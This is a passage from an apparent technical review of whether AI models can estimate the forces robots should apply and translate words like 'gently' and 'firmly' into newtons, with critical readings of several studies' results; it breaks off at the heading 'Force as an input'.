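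The GPT-4 estimates behind the 80% ranked the 12 objects by force in nearly the same order as the reference, with a rank correlation of 0.90, but the amounts were inaccurate. GPT-4 overestimated mass by a factor of 2.5 on average, and its spring constants were off by a factor of 6.5. Some errors cancelled. For example, GPT-4 estimated a 56 g mandarin at 150 g but also assumed a friction coefficient of 0.8 where the reference used 0.33, and the resulting force was only about 14% too high.

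Xie and colleagues calculated that reference, the smallest force that would hold each object, rather than measuring it. They used the object's real mass and a friction coefficient of 0.33 for everything from raspberries to spray bottles. The ranking is therefore a ranking by weight, and the experiment provides little evidence about whether GPT-4 knew the right number of newtons.

GPT-4 also misjudged the weight of unusual objects. When told to pick up a larger avocado, it estimated 200 g, the same as for an ordinary one. The avocado weighed about 306 g, and the robot succeeded in 20% of attempts. GPT-4 estimated 20 g for a wet sponge that weighed 92 g, and every attempt failed. A smaller model, GPT-3.5, did better after extra training on comparisons between objects and with a prompt that made it compare the object with lighter and heavier ones. It estimated 300 g for the avocado and 75 g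 for the sponge, and the robot's success rates rose to 100% and 90%.

### Asking for pushes and twists

Picking up an object needs only one number, but the same University of Colorado group later had a model output a full wrench, meaning three forces and three torques. In *Unfettered Forceful Skill Acquisition with Physical Reasoning and Coordinate Frame Labeling* (Xie, Conway and colleagues, 2025), a VLM, Gemini 2.0 Flash, estimated mass and friction from camera images. It then output a wrench and a duration, which a force-controlled robot carried out. The four tasks were pushing a bottle, pushing a chair on wheels, and opening and closing the lid of a tool case.

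The study covered 220 trials. It tested five ways of marking directions on the images, with 40 trials each, and its headline figure of 51% success is for the best of them. The force plans were more accurate than that suggests. Xie and colleagues scored about 67% of them as correct across the five schemes, with a range of 61% to 73%. Scores for the direction of movement varied more, from 32.5% to 80%.

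The 67% comes from lenient grading, though. A plan that was too weak or too short earned half a mark. If the robot pushed in the wrong direction, the result couldn't show whether the force was right, so the researchers judged by eye whether the amount looked reasonable. The tasks also had a wide margin for error, since moving the object anywhere from 75% to 125% of the intended distance counted as success.

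Two variations show that the model's estimates came from how the objects looked. In one, a humanoid robot pushed the chair either empty (9 kg) or with a person in it (70 kg), and the model reliably allowed for the difference, which was visible in the image. In the other, the researchers filled the bottle until it weighed 1 kg, far more than the model usually estimated, and the force the model planned was too small to move it.

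### Measuring the smallest grip that works

In *Exp-Force*, Shang, Huang and colleagues (2026) at the University of Texas at Austin measured the smallest grip force that would lift each of 129 household objects, including bottles, boxes, fruit and glassware. These measurements provide a reference answer for each object, which DeliGrasp lacked. As in DeliGrasp, the force is the sum over both fingers.

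The gripper had soft, flexible fingers with sensors for force and slip. It started with a grip of 0.25 N and raised the object 5 cm over ten seconds. Each time the sensors detected a slip, the fingers closed by about 2 mm more. The force at the end of the lift was the minimum for that attempt. The researchers took the median of three lifts and rounded it up to the next quarter of a newton, since the force readings were only accurate to about 0.2 N. For 20 objects, they checked by remote control that a weaker grip failed. The automatic procedure did not work for ten objects, including a drill and a bottle of mustard, so they found those minimums by remote control.

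They then had three VLMs predict the minimum force from one photograph. The prompt described the task and the gripper, including its material, and contained a picture of the gripper and a reference image for scale. Without any examples (the zero-shot setting), the predictions were off by between 1.14 and 1.86 N on average, mostly because they were too high. But they stayed close to the gripper's minimum of 0.25 N for light, fragile objects, which the models identified as delicate.

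### How a friction guess doubles the grip

The models' written reasoning showed the cause. Without being told to, they used the same formula as DeliGrasp, *F* = *W*/*μ*, where *W* is the object's weight in newtons, and made up a value for *μ*.

An open 236 g box of crackers weighs 0.236 × 9.8 = 2.3 N. The model assumed a friction coefficient of about 0.6, a reasonable value for cardboard against a hard finger, so the formula gives a grip force of 2.3 / 0.6 = 3.9 N. But the measured minimum was only 2 N, which corresponds to an effective coefficient of 2.3 / 2 = 1.2. The soft fingers bend around an object and support it partly by their shape, so they can hold it with less force than flat, rigid fingers could. The effective coefficient was above 1 for most of the 129 objects.

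The weight cancels when one divides the guess by the true minimum:

*F*<sub>guess</sub> / *F*<sub>min</sub> = *μ*<sub>real</sub> / *μ*<sub>assumed</sub>

For the cracker box this is 1.2 / 0.6 = 2, so the friction error alone doubles the grip force. The model's final answer was 5.5 N, or 2.75 times the minimum, so it must also have included a safety margin or been based on a heavier box, perhaps a full one. The gripper crushed the box at that force.

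The cancellation also explains how a model can rank objects well by the grip force they need but estimate the force itself badly. If the real friction coefficient is twice the assumed one for every object, every estimate is double the force needed, but the ranking is still correct. The error grows with weight, from about 0.8 N for a 100 g object to 4.9 N for a 600 g one. In practice, friction varies between objects, so the ranking is slightly off too. For example, a slippery vegetable peeler needed far more grip force than expected from its weight.

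### What a few examples add

Exp-Force addresses this by showing the model similar objects that the robot has already lifted. A VLM first describes the new object in words. A separate model converts the description and the photograph into a list of numbers, which the system uses to find the most similar objects in its records. The VLM then receives the six or seven closest matches, each with its name, mass, description, photograph and measured minimum force, and predicts the force for the new object. Shang and colleagues tested this on the 129 objects in five rounds, holding back a fifth of them each time so that the model never saw the measured force for an object it was being tested on.

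| Model | Average error, no examples | Average error, with examples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 1.86 N | 0.56 N |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.14 N | 0.46 N |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.52 N | 0.43 N |

Gemini 3.1 Pro's error fell by 72% when it was given examples of similar objects. Its answer for the cracker box cited a muffin-mix box and a toothpaste box with similar smooth cardboard. Using random examples instead gave worse results, as did just averaging the forces of the retrieved objects. Going beyond ten examples improved the results little.

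The VLM's own reasoning accounts for only part of the improvement. Most of it seems to come from having force measurements for this gripper, which took about an hour of robot time to collect. Shang and colleagues also trained two small conventional predictors on the same measurements, using features from existing image models, and these were off by 0.50 and 0.51 N. The best VLM's lead of 0.07 N is smaller than the variation between rounds, about 0.13 N.

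The researchers then tried 30 new objects on the real robot, with Gemini 3 Flash choosing the force five times for each.

| Force chosen | No examples | With examples |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable | 63% | 87.3% |
| Too strong | 34% | 1.3% |
| Too weak | 3% | 11.3% |

A force counted as too strong if it was more than three times the minimum or more than 4 N above it. These limits are generous, since the guess for the cracker box, at 2.75 times the minimum and 3.5 N above it, would fall within both. The model without examples made larger errors with a champagne glass, assuming it was slippery and choosing between 3.6 and 7 N when the glass needed 1 N.

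The examples also made weak grips nearly four times as common. Shang and colleagues expect this to matter little, because a robot can tighten its grip when it senses slipping, and doing so corrected every weak grasp in their tests. A robot can't uncrush a box, so an estimate that is too low is usually better than one that is too high, at least for a gripper that can detect slip.

### Reading force from video

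Estimating the force for an object at rest depends partly on prior knowledge of similar objects. A robot watching a task in progress could instead use visible signs of force, such as a bending finger or a door that suddenly gives. It would also be useful to estimate force from the many existing videos that lack force measurements.

In *Can Visual World Models See Force?*, Tristram, Killeen and Navab (2026) looked for this ability inside 13 models, some in several versions. The models included image and video encoders, which turn pictures into numerical features; world models, which predict how a scene will develop; and VLA models such as π0 and OpenVLA. None had been trained on force.

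Two datasets supplied video with matching force measurements. In Hoi!, people open drawers, doors and cabinets with a handheld gripper that measures force. In RH20T, people remotely control robots that have force sensors at the wrist to perform more than 140 tasks.

The researchers kept each model fixed and trained a probe, a very simple readout, on its internal features. Each video frame is divided into patches, and the model represents patch *k* at time *t* by a list of numbers *z*<sub>*t*,*k*</sub>. The probe computes one score per patch and keeps the highest:

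score<sub>*t*</sub> = max<sub>*k*</sub> (*w* · *z*<sub>*t*,*k*</sub> + *b*)

The probe learns only the weights *w* and the constant *b*, and a fixed rescaling converts the score into newtons. A probe this simple can hardly compute the force itself, so it succeeds only if the features already contain the force in an accessible form.

Tristram and colleagues measured three things. Contact detection is the chance that a moment with contact (at least 2 N) gets a higher prediction than a moment without it, where guessing gives 0.5. Tracking is the correlation between predicted and measured force during a contact. For the amount of force they used

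*R*² = 1 − Σ(*y* − *ŷ*)² / Σ(*y* − *ȳ*)²

where *y* is the measured force, *ŷ* the predicted force and *ȳ* the average force during contact. A perfect prediction gives 1. Always answering with the average gives 0, and anything worse than that is negative. These are some of the results on Hoi! with a camera mounted on the gripper:

| Model | Type | Contact detection | Tracking | Amount (*R*²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
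| V-JEPA 2.1 | Video encoder | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.17 |
| DINOv3 | Image encoder | 0.90 | 0.41 | 0.01 |
| DreamZero | World model with robot training | 0.84 | 0.46 | −0.12 |
| π0 | VLA model | 0.86 | 0.23 | −0.10 |
| OpenVLA | VLA model | 0.80 | 0.15 | −0.06 |

Every model detected contact well above chance, including DINOv3, which processes one still image at a time. Hardly any captured the amount of force, and the best, V-JEPA 2.1, explained at most 17% of its variation. When the camera showed the person's hand from a distance, every model predicted force less accurately than if it had always given the average.

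The VLA models were the weakest group at tracking force. On RH20T, the forces read from π0 and from GR00T, another VLA model, varied less than a fifth as much as the real ones. Tristram and colleagues suggest that training never requires a model to represent force, because it can imitate a demonstrated movement without doing so. Robot training did not reliably help the other models either. The researchers compared four models with the versions they had started from. Only DreamZero tracked force better than its starting version, and only on Hoi!.

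Strong forces were easier to track than weak ones. On RH20T, V-JEPA's tracking score reached 0.48 for contacts that peaked above 20 N, but no model exceeded 0.04 for those that peaked below 5 N. Nearly half the contacts were that light, and most of the grips in Exp-Force would be too. In one recording of a robot pressing the button on a power strip, none of the models shown tracked the force.

A poor score could also be caused by the probe itself. Neither rescaling its output after the fact nor training it with different measures of error changed the results much. A more complex readout might still extract more information about force, but a policy that has to use that information also benefits from having it in an accessible form.

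### Asking multimodal models directly

Tristram and colleagues also asked GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1, Gemini 3.1 Pro and the small open model Qwen3.5-9B to state the peak force, in newtons, of each of 131 contacts in Hoi! They gave each model 16 frames per contact and a short explanation of the setup, but no examples.

GPT-6 Astra was best at ordering the contacts from weak to strong, with a correlation of 0.46 between its answers and the measured peak forces. But it overestimated nearly every force and was off by 11.2 N on average. Claude Fable 5.1 had the smallest average error, 5.7 N, but its correlation was only 0.09, so its answers were almost no help in telling strong contacts from weak ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 0 N for 77 of the 131 contacts. Qwen gave a usable number for 94 contacts, and 75 of those numbers were either 5 or 10 N.

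Always answering with the median peak force from the training recordings gave an error of 6.7 N. Claude Fable 5.1 did a little better, but a model can achieve this by giving a typical force each time, much as the models in *QuantiPhy* fell back on typical speeds. GPT-6 Astra's answers are arguably more useful despite their larger error. If a model ranks contacts correctly by force but gets the scale wrong, a few measured examples might correct the scale, as they did for grip force in Exp-Force. Nobody has reported trying this with video, and a correlation of 0.46 would still leave large errors.

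### Training on force labels

Tristram and colleagues improved V-JEPA 2.1's results by training it further on the force measurements in RH20T. On test recordings from the same collection, tracking rose from 0.19 to 0.33 and *R*² from 0.10 to 0.23. The videos had not changed, so they already contained signs of force that the original model had not made accessible.

Part of this carried over to Hoi!, which has different tasks and a different sensor. With the probe from RH20T unchanged, tracking on the gripper camera was 0.21, compared with 0.03 before the extra training. The amounts of force did not carry over, and *R*² was strongly negative. When the researchers trained a new probe on Hoi!, tracking improved from 0.43 to 0.52, but the gain in *R*² was too small to distinguish from chance. The model had learned something general about when force rises and falls, but predicting force in newtons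 still required measurements from the new setup. Results for the more distant camera did not improve.

### Missing knowledge or missing information?

A model can misjudge force because of a gap in what it has learned, or because it has no way of knowing some fact about the particular gripper or object. Both kinds of error occur in the experiments.

The model in DeliGrasp got the wet sponge wrong because it lacked knowledge, or at least failed to use it. The prompt included the word "wet", and a wet sponge is heavier than a dry one. Extra training and a better prompt fixed the error without adding any facts about the sponge. Missing knowledge also partly explains the failure to read force from video, since force labels helped with the same videos. Better models and more training data should reduce such errors. GPT-4 is an old model, and a current one may well handle the sponge without help.

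The one-kilogram bottle is an example of missing information. Suppose an opaque bottle weighs 30 g empty and 530 g full, and the gripper's effective friction coefficient is 1.2. The smallest safe grip is about 0.25 N when the bottle is empty and 4.3 N when it is full, but the photograph is the same, so even a model with perfect knowledge of physics would have to guess. Shang and colleagues name this as a limit of their method, which also relies on a single image. To find out how heavy the bottle is, the robot has to lift it a little, or someone has to say whether it is full.

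The friction error in Exp-Force is harder to classify. The prompt described the soft fingers, so a better model arguably would have inferred a strong hold. But the description doesn't show that the effective coefficient is 1.2 rather than 0.8, and a person would have to try the gripper to find out. Once the model had examples, removing the gripper description raised the error by at most 0.034 N, so the measured forces gave the model nearly all the information that the description did. Each example also includes an object's mass and shape, so giving the model only a measured friction coefficient would be a cleaner test of how much of the error is due to friction.

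If the main problem is missing information about the gripper, a larger VLM or more text about objects such as eggs won't solve it. The robot needs measurements from its own fingers, either from a short calibration, such as the hour-long one in Exp-Force, or from training with touch, as in Tactile-VLA, which can grasp objects absent from its training. Those measurements go out of date when the fingers change. Replacing soft fingers with hard, smooth ones could lower the effective friction coefficient from 1.2 to 0.6, and the old examples would then lead the model to choose half the force it needs.

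## How do robots learn what "gently" and "firmly" mean in newtons?

When a user says "hold the cup gently", the robot should use less force than it normally would for a cup, but the phrase doesn't specify how much less. To teach robots what such words mean, engineers usually train a model on phrases paired with forces. To make the pairs, people can choose a force to suit each phrase, or engineers can set a force and then label it with a word.

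### What people do when told "softly"

Tejwani and colleagues studied how ten people, aged 21 to 32, matched phrases with forces. In one task, each person held the end of a robot arm and moved it to match 42 phrases, such as "smoothly right" or "backward quickly", while a sensor recorded the force. A typical movement lasted two to four seconds. In the other task, the arm pushed the person's hand in a random direction with 0.5 to 15 N for one to four seconds, and the person described the push using a list of 18 directions and 12 modifiers. The modifiers included "softly", "lightly" and "harshly", but not "gently" or "firmly".

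The study gives no figure for how far the ten people agreed with each other. Tejwani and colleagues do warn that one description, such as "gently left", could go with "remarkably different force profiles across users". To allow for such differences, they rescaled the forces before training their model:

*f*′ = (*f* − *f*<sub>min</sub>) / (*f*<sub>max</sub> − *f*<sub>min</sub>)

Rescaling sets the weakest force to 0 and the strongest to 1. Suppose one person's pushes range from 1 to 5 N and another's from 4 to 20 N. Rescaling each person's data separately turns both a 2 N push from the first and an 8 N push from the second into 0.25. A model trained on the rescaled data can learn that "softly" sits below "harshly", but not how many newtons either word means to a particular person.

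The model consists of two linked networks, one for phrases and one for forces. Each compresses its input to 16 numbers, and training brings the numbers for a matching phrase and force close together, so the model can translate phrases into forces and forces into phrases. Tejwani and colleagues scored its descriptions of forces by their similarity to the participants' own words, with 1 for identical wording. The best version scored 0.78 for whole phrases, but it was much more reliable at naming a push's direction, such as "left", than at choosing a modifier, such as "soft". The 0.78 is the average of the scores for these two parts, and the modifier score was only 0.58, so the direction score must have been about 0.98.

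These scores compare the model with the participants and don't measure agreement between participants. People may have used the modifiers inconsistently, or the model may have confused near-synonyms such as "softly" and "lightly". The participants were also moving an arm through the air rather than handling an egg or closing a lid, so their forces reflect the adverb more than any object.

### Adding force to the model's output

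*Tactile-VLA*, a July 2025 paper from Tsinghua University, pairs adverbs with forces for a particular task. It starts from the VLA model π0 and adds touch as an input and force as an output.

Sensors in the fingertips measure how hard an object presses against them and drags along them. A small network turns the recent readings into a token, a list of numbers in the same format the model uses for words and pieces of images. The model processes all the tokens together, so the word "softly" can affect how it interprets a touch reading.

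For each step, the model then outputs a target position and a target force. A controller compares the target force with the measured force and, if the difference exceeds a threshold, shifts the commanded position:

*x*<sub>c</sub> = *x*<sub>target</sub> + *A*(*F*<sub>target</sub> − *F*<sub>measured</sub>)

The gain *A* is the distance the hand moves for each newton of difference between the target force and the reading. With a gain of 0.5 mm/N, a target of 3 N and a reading of 1 N, the hand moves 1 mm further into the surface. If the reading is above the target, the hand backs off.

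The predicted position still affects the result. Suppose the model places the target a distance *d* beyond the surface, and the hand settles where the controller wants it. Leaving the threshold aside, the force is then

*F* = *F*<sub>target</sub> + *d*/*A*

With a gain of 0.5 mm/N, a 1 mm error in locating the surface changes the force by 2 N, as it would with a spring of 2,000 N/m. A larger gain reduces this effect but can make the hand overshoot and oscillate. The controller corrects applied force by moving the hand, and corrects grip force by opening or closing the fingers, so a robot can hold a plug tightly and still insert it softly.

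The forces in the training data had to match the words. People controlling a robot remotely usually can't feel what it touches, so the researchers recorded demonstrations with a handheld gripper fitted with touch sensors. They collected 100 demonstrations labelled as soft and 100 labelled as hard for pulling out a USB plug and inserting it in another socket. For a similar task with a phone or laptop-style charger and a power strip, they collected 100 demonstrations with no force words.

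The table gives the measured forces in newtons. On the USB task, only "softly" and "hard" had appeared in training.

| Task and adverb | Tactile-VLA | π0 | π0-fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| USB, "softly" | 0.51 | 2.41 | 2.61 |
| USB, "gently" | 0.75 | 2.35 | 2.79 |
| USB, "firmly" | 1.98 | 2.72 | 2.45 |
| USB, "rigidly" | 2.42 | 2.53 | 2.26 |
| USB, "hard" | 2.57 | 2.68 | 2.33 |
| Charger, "softly" | 4.68 | 6.61 | 7.37 |
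| Charger, "hard" | 9.13 | 5.69 | 6.42 |

The model applied sensible forces for the unfamiliar words, with "gently" close to "softly" and "firmly" nearer to "hard". It had presumably kept some of what its VLM learned from text about which words have similar meanings. The two comparison models, whose outputs did not include force, pushed about equally hard for every word on the USB task. On the charger, both pushed harder for "softly" than for "hard".

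Tactile-VLA also succeeded more often, completing the charger task in 90% of attempts, compared with 40% for π0 and 25% for π0-fast. With the USB plug, it succeeded in 35% of attempts, compared with 5% for π0 and 0% for π0-fast. Although it had learned to push a USB plug softly or hard on request, it still failed to insert one in most attempts.

### What carried over to the charger

Nobody had shown the model a soft or hard charger insertion, yet it used more force for "hard" than for "softly", as it had in the USB task. The amounts and the ratio between them changed, however. For "softly", the model pushed the charger with 4.68 N, compared with 0.51 N for the USB plug. This was almost twice the force it had used for "hard" on the USB plug. The "softly" force was a fifth of the "hard" force with the USB plug, but about half with the charger.

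The adverb most likely raised or lowered the force from a level the model had learned from the charger demonstrations. People use such words in roughly the same way.

However, the socket may account for part of the 4.68 N. A charger's pins won't slide in until the push exceeds the friction of the contacts, so a successful insertion requires at least that much force. The researchers report the force applied but not the target the model set, so it's unclear how much the model's target determined the result. Pressing a sponge would be a better test, because a sponge gives way under any force.

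The evidence also comes from only two words and one pair of tasks with nearly the same movements. The paper doesn't report how many trials these forces come from or how much they varied. The difference between 4.68 and 9.13 N is probably real, but the smaller one between "rigidly" (2.42 N) and "hard" (2.57 N) could easily be due to chance.

### Choosing a grip without an adverb

The same model had to pick a suitable grip from the object alone. The researchers trained it with 50 demonstrations for each of six objects in three groups: heavy and solid (an iron cube and a battery), light and solid (a wooden block and a charger), and light and fragile (a pitaya and a melon). They added six objects it had never handled, including a nail, a blueberry and a paper box. A grasp counted as successful if the robot lifted the object on the first attempt without visibly deforming it.

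With ten attempts per object, Tactile-VLA succeeded in 55 of 60 grasps of familiar objects and 55 of 60 grasps of new ones. On the new objects, π0 succeeded in 16 of 60 and π0-fast in 15. Neither ever lifted the blueberry or the paper box without damage. In a separate measurement with five trials per object, Tactile-VLA gripped the heavy objects hardest and the fragile ones most lightly.

The researchers conclude that the VLM's knowledge of objects had transferred to touch. That may be right, but the experiment does not isolate the effect of that knowledge, because the policy also received touch readings while it closed its fingers, and a blueberry feels different from a steel ball. Researchers could measure how much of the result came from recognising the object by hiding the touch readings until the model had set its first target force. Each new object also belonged to one of the three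 trained groups, so the model needed to sort it into the right group more than to work out a new force.

### Replaying old demonstrations at new forces

Recording soft and hard demonstrations by hand takes time, and most existing collections contain only one version of each task. *Tabero* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) created the missing versions in simulation. Researchers from Nvidia and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (Guangzhou) presented it at ICML, a machine-learning conference.

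The researchers replayed demonstrations from the LIBERO benchmark in another simulator, using a gripper with simulated touch sensors. Each sensor is a soft pad with a grid of markers that shift when something presses or drags on it. They replayed the same movements with the gripper's stiffness set to 2,000, 500 or 200 N/m. Grip force depends on stiffness times distance, so the same closing movement squeezed the object much less at the lower settings.

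They then added an adverb to each instruction. Replays at 2,000 N/m got "firmly" or "tightly", and those at the lower settings got "gently" or "softly", as in "softly pick up the alphabet soup and place it in the basket". The resulting data include examples of the same object and movement with different words and forces, which most training data lack.

The robot often drops things when its grip is weak. Averaged over four groups of tasks, the robot completed 60% of the replays at 2,000 N/m, 50% at 500 N/m and 36% at 200 N/m. Wu and colleagues therefore ran their main experiments on nine tasks from the group where a weak grip worked best. In each task, the robot picks up a grocery item and places it in a basket.

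### Separate loops for grip and push

The model trained on these data, also based on π0, predicts the hand's movement, the width of the gripper and three components of force at each fingertip. During training, it minimises

*L* = (1/*D*) Σ<sub>*d*</sub> *w*<sub>*d*</sub> *e*<sub>*d*</sub>²

where *D* is the number of outputs and *e*<sub>*d*</sub> is the error in output *d*. The weight *w*<sub>*d*</sub> was 1 for the movement outputs and 0.1 for the force outputs. Training a policy to predict measured force alongside movement in this way is called force supervision, and setting the force weight to zero turns it off.

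Wu and colleagues took their controller design from Tactile-VLA and extended the control of grip. The controller calculates grip force from the weaker of the two fingers:

*F*<sub>grip</sub> = 2 × min(*N*<sub>left</sub>, *N*<sub>right</sub>)

where *N* is the force with which each finger pushes inwards. If the left finger pushes with 12 N and the right with 10 N, the grip force is 20 N. The remaining 2 N moves the object to the right, and the controller counts it as applied force.

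Each force has its own feedback loop. For every newton of error, the grip loop changes the gripper's width by 0.8 mm, and the applied-force loop shifts the hand by 0.1 mm. The grip loop's target is 1.6 times the force the model predicted. A correction proportional to the error weakens as the error shrinks and tends to stop short of its target, which is presumably why the researchers set the target above the predicted force.

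Besides success, they judged the results by the average grip force, the average applied force, and the peak of each. The peak is the average of the highest 5% of readings in an episode, so a single odd reading affects it less than it would affect the maximum.

### What "gently" cost in dropped groceries

During testing, the gripper's stiffness stayed at 2,000 N/m for every instruction, so any difference between "firmly" and "gently" had to come from the forces the model output. Each pair of figures in this table gives "firmly" or "tightly" first and "gently" or "softly" second.

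| Training data for "gently" | Success | Average grip force | Peak grip force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replays at 500 N/m | 87% / 79% | 31.3 / 8.5 N | 61.3 / 19.9 N |
| Replays at 200 N/m | 86% / 52% | 32.4 / 3.7 N | 62.7 / 11.4 N |
| Replays at 200 N/m, with only open and close commands and no touch input | 86% / 87% | 35.8 / 34.6 N | 65.7 / 65.0 N |

On their conference poster, Wu and colleagues highlight the reductions in average grip force, which were 73% with the 500 N/m data and 89% with the 200 N/m data. With the 200 N/m data, however, the robot failed at nearly half the tasks when told to be gentle. The 500 N/m data offer a much better compromise for these objects, since the success rate fell by only 8 points.

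The words affected how hard the robot squeezed more than how hard it bumped into things. With the 200 N/m data, peak applied force was 6.9 N for "firmly" and 5.1 N for "gently". That makes sense, because the researchers had varied the stiffness of the fingers but not the arm's movements, so the model had no examples of the arm approaching or making contact more gently.

### Touch input or force targets?

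The adverbs had no effect on the model in the last row of the table, and the poster concludes that "vision alone cannot regulate contact forces". But besides lacking touch, that model differed from the others in having learned from commands that only opened or closed the gripper, and in having no target forces to predict.

A further experiment separates touch input from force supervision. All these versions trained on the 200 N/m data:

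| Version | Success, firm | Success, gentle | Average grip force, firm / gentle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither touch input nor force supervision | 0% | 0% | 0.0 / 0.0 N |
| Touch input only (marker positions) | 40% | 1% | 2.9 / 2.0 N |
| Force supervision only | 82% | 45% | 30.4 / 3.1 N |
| Both | 86% | 52% | 32.4 / 3.7 N |

Force supervision accounts for most of the improvement. Without touch input, the model still reached success rates of 82% and 45%, and it gripped about ten times as hard for "firmly" as for "gently". Adding the marker positions raised success by 4 and 7 points. With 50 trials on each of the nine tasks, a 7-point gain is near the limit of what chance could produce. Another way of adding touch lowered success on gentle tasks to 31%.

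The zeros in the first row are probably weak evidence about touch. The recorded gripper width is the width at which the object stopped the fingers. A model that reproduces this width without commanding any force closes its fingers until they just meet the object, so the distance that produces the squeeze is close to zero. A robot could pick up these groceries by sight, as the model with plain open and close commands did in 86% of attempts.

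The same group revisits the experiment in *Tacinf* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026). They attribute the main gains to learning force targets and having a controller that can carry them out. They also point out that even in the version without touch input, the controller used measured fingertip forces to correct the grip. The experiment therefore shows that the part of the system that interprets "gently" can rely largely on words and images if another part of the system checks the force, but not that a robot can manage without force sensors.

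### Words the model had never seen

Wu and colleagues also tested two adverbs that were missing from the training data. The average grip force was 14.5 N for "lightly" and 18.1 N for "forcefully". They describe these as intermediate forces that match the words' meanings, and in the poster they call the result "zero-shot compositional understanding".

The measured forces only weakly support this reading. "Forcefully" produced a force almost exactly midway between the trained forces of 3.7 and 32.4 N (the midpoint is 18.05 N). That is little more than half the force for "firmly", though most speakers would expect "forcefully" to be at least as strong. "Lightly" produced nearly four times the force of "gently" and "softly", despite being close to them in meaning. A model that didn't recognise either word and defaulted to a middling force would give much the same result. So would a model that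 gripped firmly on some attempts and gently on others, which the averages can't rule out.

In support of the researchers' reading, the model applied less force for "lightly" than for "forcefully", as did two other versions that received touch in different forms. One version applied 9.5 N for "lightly" and 11.0 N for "forcefully", and the other applied 10.6 and 11.8 N. But all three versions learned from the same data, so they aren't independent tests. The two new words differed by only 1.2 to 3.6 N, compared with 25 to 29 N between the trained words. At best, the model weakly distinguished the stronger new word from the gentler one.

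Tactile-VLA did much better with unfamiliar words, placing "gently" within 0.24 N of "softly". The two systems differ in their tasks, data and the words tested, and neither paper investigates how well a model keeps its knowledge of language while it learns about force. Until someone does, it is safer to train a robot on every force word its users are likely to say.

### From simulation to a real gripper

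The Tabero experiments took place entirely in simulation. For Tacinf, Wu and colleagues trained policies on simulated data and then ran them on a real robot arm. The robot had to put three grocery items (a Vitasoy drink carton, a Coca-Cola and cookies) into a basket, either firmly or gently. People first demonstrated each combination of item and force level 30 times by remote control. The researchers then replayed the demonstrations in a simulated copy of the scene at different gripper settings.

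The four most successful policies completed between 87% and 100% of the real tasks on average, depending on the policy and the adverb. All four gripped all three items harder for "firmly" than for "gently", which makes 12 comparisons out of 12. But the difference was much smaller than in simulation:

| Average over four policies and three items | "Firmly" | "Gently" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
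| Simulation | 19.8 N | 7.6 N | 12.1 N |
| Real robot | 12.7 N | 8.3 N | 4.4 N |

In one case, a policy gripped the simulated cookies with 24.5 N for "firmly" and 7.5 N for "gently", but the real ones with 6.9 N and 6.3 N, a difference a user would hardly notice. Some of the shrinkage may come from the sensors, whose readings depend on where the object touches the pad, so Wu and colleagues use the real forces only to compare trends. They attribute differences between predicted and measured forces to the settings of the gripper's controller.

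Success carried over from simulation to the robot far better than force did. Among the six policies that completed any tasks, success in simulation and success on the robot had a correlation of 0.96. Simulation could therefore be a good way to choose between policies but a poor way to predict how much force a particular gripper will apply when told to act "firmly".

The feedback loops also mattered on the real robot, because a robot that has learned the right target force still needs a controller that can reach it. In tests of other skills that did not involve adverbs, switching off force feedback cut the blackboard-wiping score to zero and the card-swiping score from 7 to 3 out of 10.

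Tacinf also includes a handheld gripper for recording demonstrations. A motor in its trigger resists the operator's finger in proportion to the load on the gripper, so a person asked to hold something gently can feel how hard the gripper is squeezing. Policies trained only on these handheld recordings failed every firm task in tests with objects in new positions. Policies trained on a mixture of handheld, simulated and remote-control data did better. With new objects in new positions, they succeeded in 60% of attempts, compared with 20% for policies trained on remote-control data alone.

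### Putting the scale in a prompt

A general VLM can also choose a force without training on force labels, if an engineer tells it what range is available. Kato, Kiyokawa and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Replanning Human–Robot Collaborative Tasks with Vision–Language Models*, as an addition to a system in which a robot helps a person with assembly work by holding parts or fetching tools. They give "hold it tightly" as an example of an instruction such a robot should understand.

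In the preliminary test, the prompt set ranges for the gripper's force and opening width, and the VLM adjusted both from a starting value. It lowered the force for "hold it lightly" and raised the force and width for "hold it firmly". It made smaller changes for "loosen it slightly" and "tighten it a little". Kato and colleagues report no forces and no number of trials for this test, and their main experiments used position control without adjusting force. The result suggests that a VLM can identify whether an adverb calls for more or less force, which is easier than working out a suitable range in newtons, and the engineers who wrote the prompt supplied that range.

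### Whose "gently"?

The trained models depend on engineers' choices in a similar way. In Tabero, "gently" meant a stiffness of 500 N/m in one dataset and 200 N/m in another. When told to handle the same groceries gently, the model trained on the first dataset used an average grip of 8.5 N, and the model trained on the second used 3.7 N.

Even with one choice of settings, the label doesn't correspond to a fixed force. In the replays, the robot squeezed one item with an average of 24.0 N at 500 N/m, labeled "gently", and another with 22.6 N at 2,000 N/m, labeled "firmly". The first item was probably wider, since the robot squeezes wider objects harder at the same stiffness. People also adjust a gentle grip to the object, but they go by its weight or fragility, and width is a poor guide to either.

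Tacinf comes closer to human usage because it compared the predicted forces with those that operators had used for the same instructions. In simulation, the average difference was between 0.5 and 1.4 N, depending on the policy. The operators' idea of a gentle grip may still differ from that of the robot's eventual user.

The difference matters most when the robot touches people. In an experiment in *Bidirectional Human-Robot Communication for Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026), a robot wiped participants' forearms with a washcloth and changed its force when they asked. The researchers set no target force because they regarded the right amount as subjective. Users may not want to enter a number instead. In *PrioriTouch* (2025), where a robot arm rested against people's bodies, 10 of 11 participants preferred describing the contact to setting its magnitude.

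Kato and colleagues propose mapping each user's expressions to that user's own numerical ranges. A model that already orders the words correctly might need only two examples from a user to do this for a given object:

*F* = *F*<sub>gentle</sub> + *s*(*F*<sub>firm</sub> − *F*<sub>gentle</sub>)

A user could show the robot a gentle grip and a firm grip, and the robot could then set its force between those two according to the word's place on the model's scale, from 0 for "gently" to 1 for "firmly". If the two grips measure 2 N and 12 N, a word halfway along the scale means 7 N. None of these studies tested such a method. A natural first test would use the recordings that Tejwani and colleagues made of ten people acting out the same kinds of phrases, with the original forces from before the rescaling.

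## Does a force sensor settle how hard to push?

A force sensor measures how hard a robot is pushing, but not how hard the user wants it to push. For some tasks the measurement is enough. When inserting a plug, for example, the robot can push until it detects that the plug is seated. But a sponge can clean a vase at many different forces, and the right one depends on how delicate the vase is and what the user asked for.

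A force-aware policy takes force or touch as input, predicts it, or commands it. Researchers have built many since 2025, and they differ mainly in how they use the force signal.

### Force as an input

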